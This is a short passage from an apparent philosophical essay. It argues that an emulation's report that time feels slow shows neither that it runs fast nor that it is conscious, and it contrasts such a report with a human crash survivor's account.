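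A feeling that time has slowed is also unreliable evidence that a mind is running fast. The psilocybin trials suggest that time can drag for people who are no quicker than usual. An emulation that complained of slow time might be running fast, but it might also be bored, or its simulated brain chemistry might have changed.

We take a crash survivor's words as a report of an experience because we already have good reason to think that people are conscious. We would still be trying to find out whether a computer is conscious, and neither a fast processor nor a sentence about time standing still would show that it experiences time at all.
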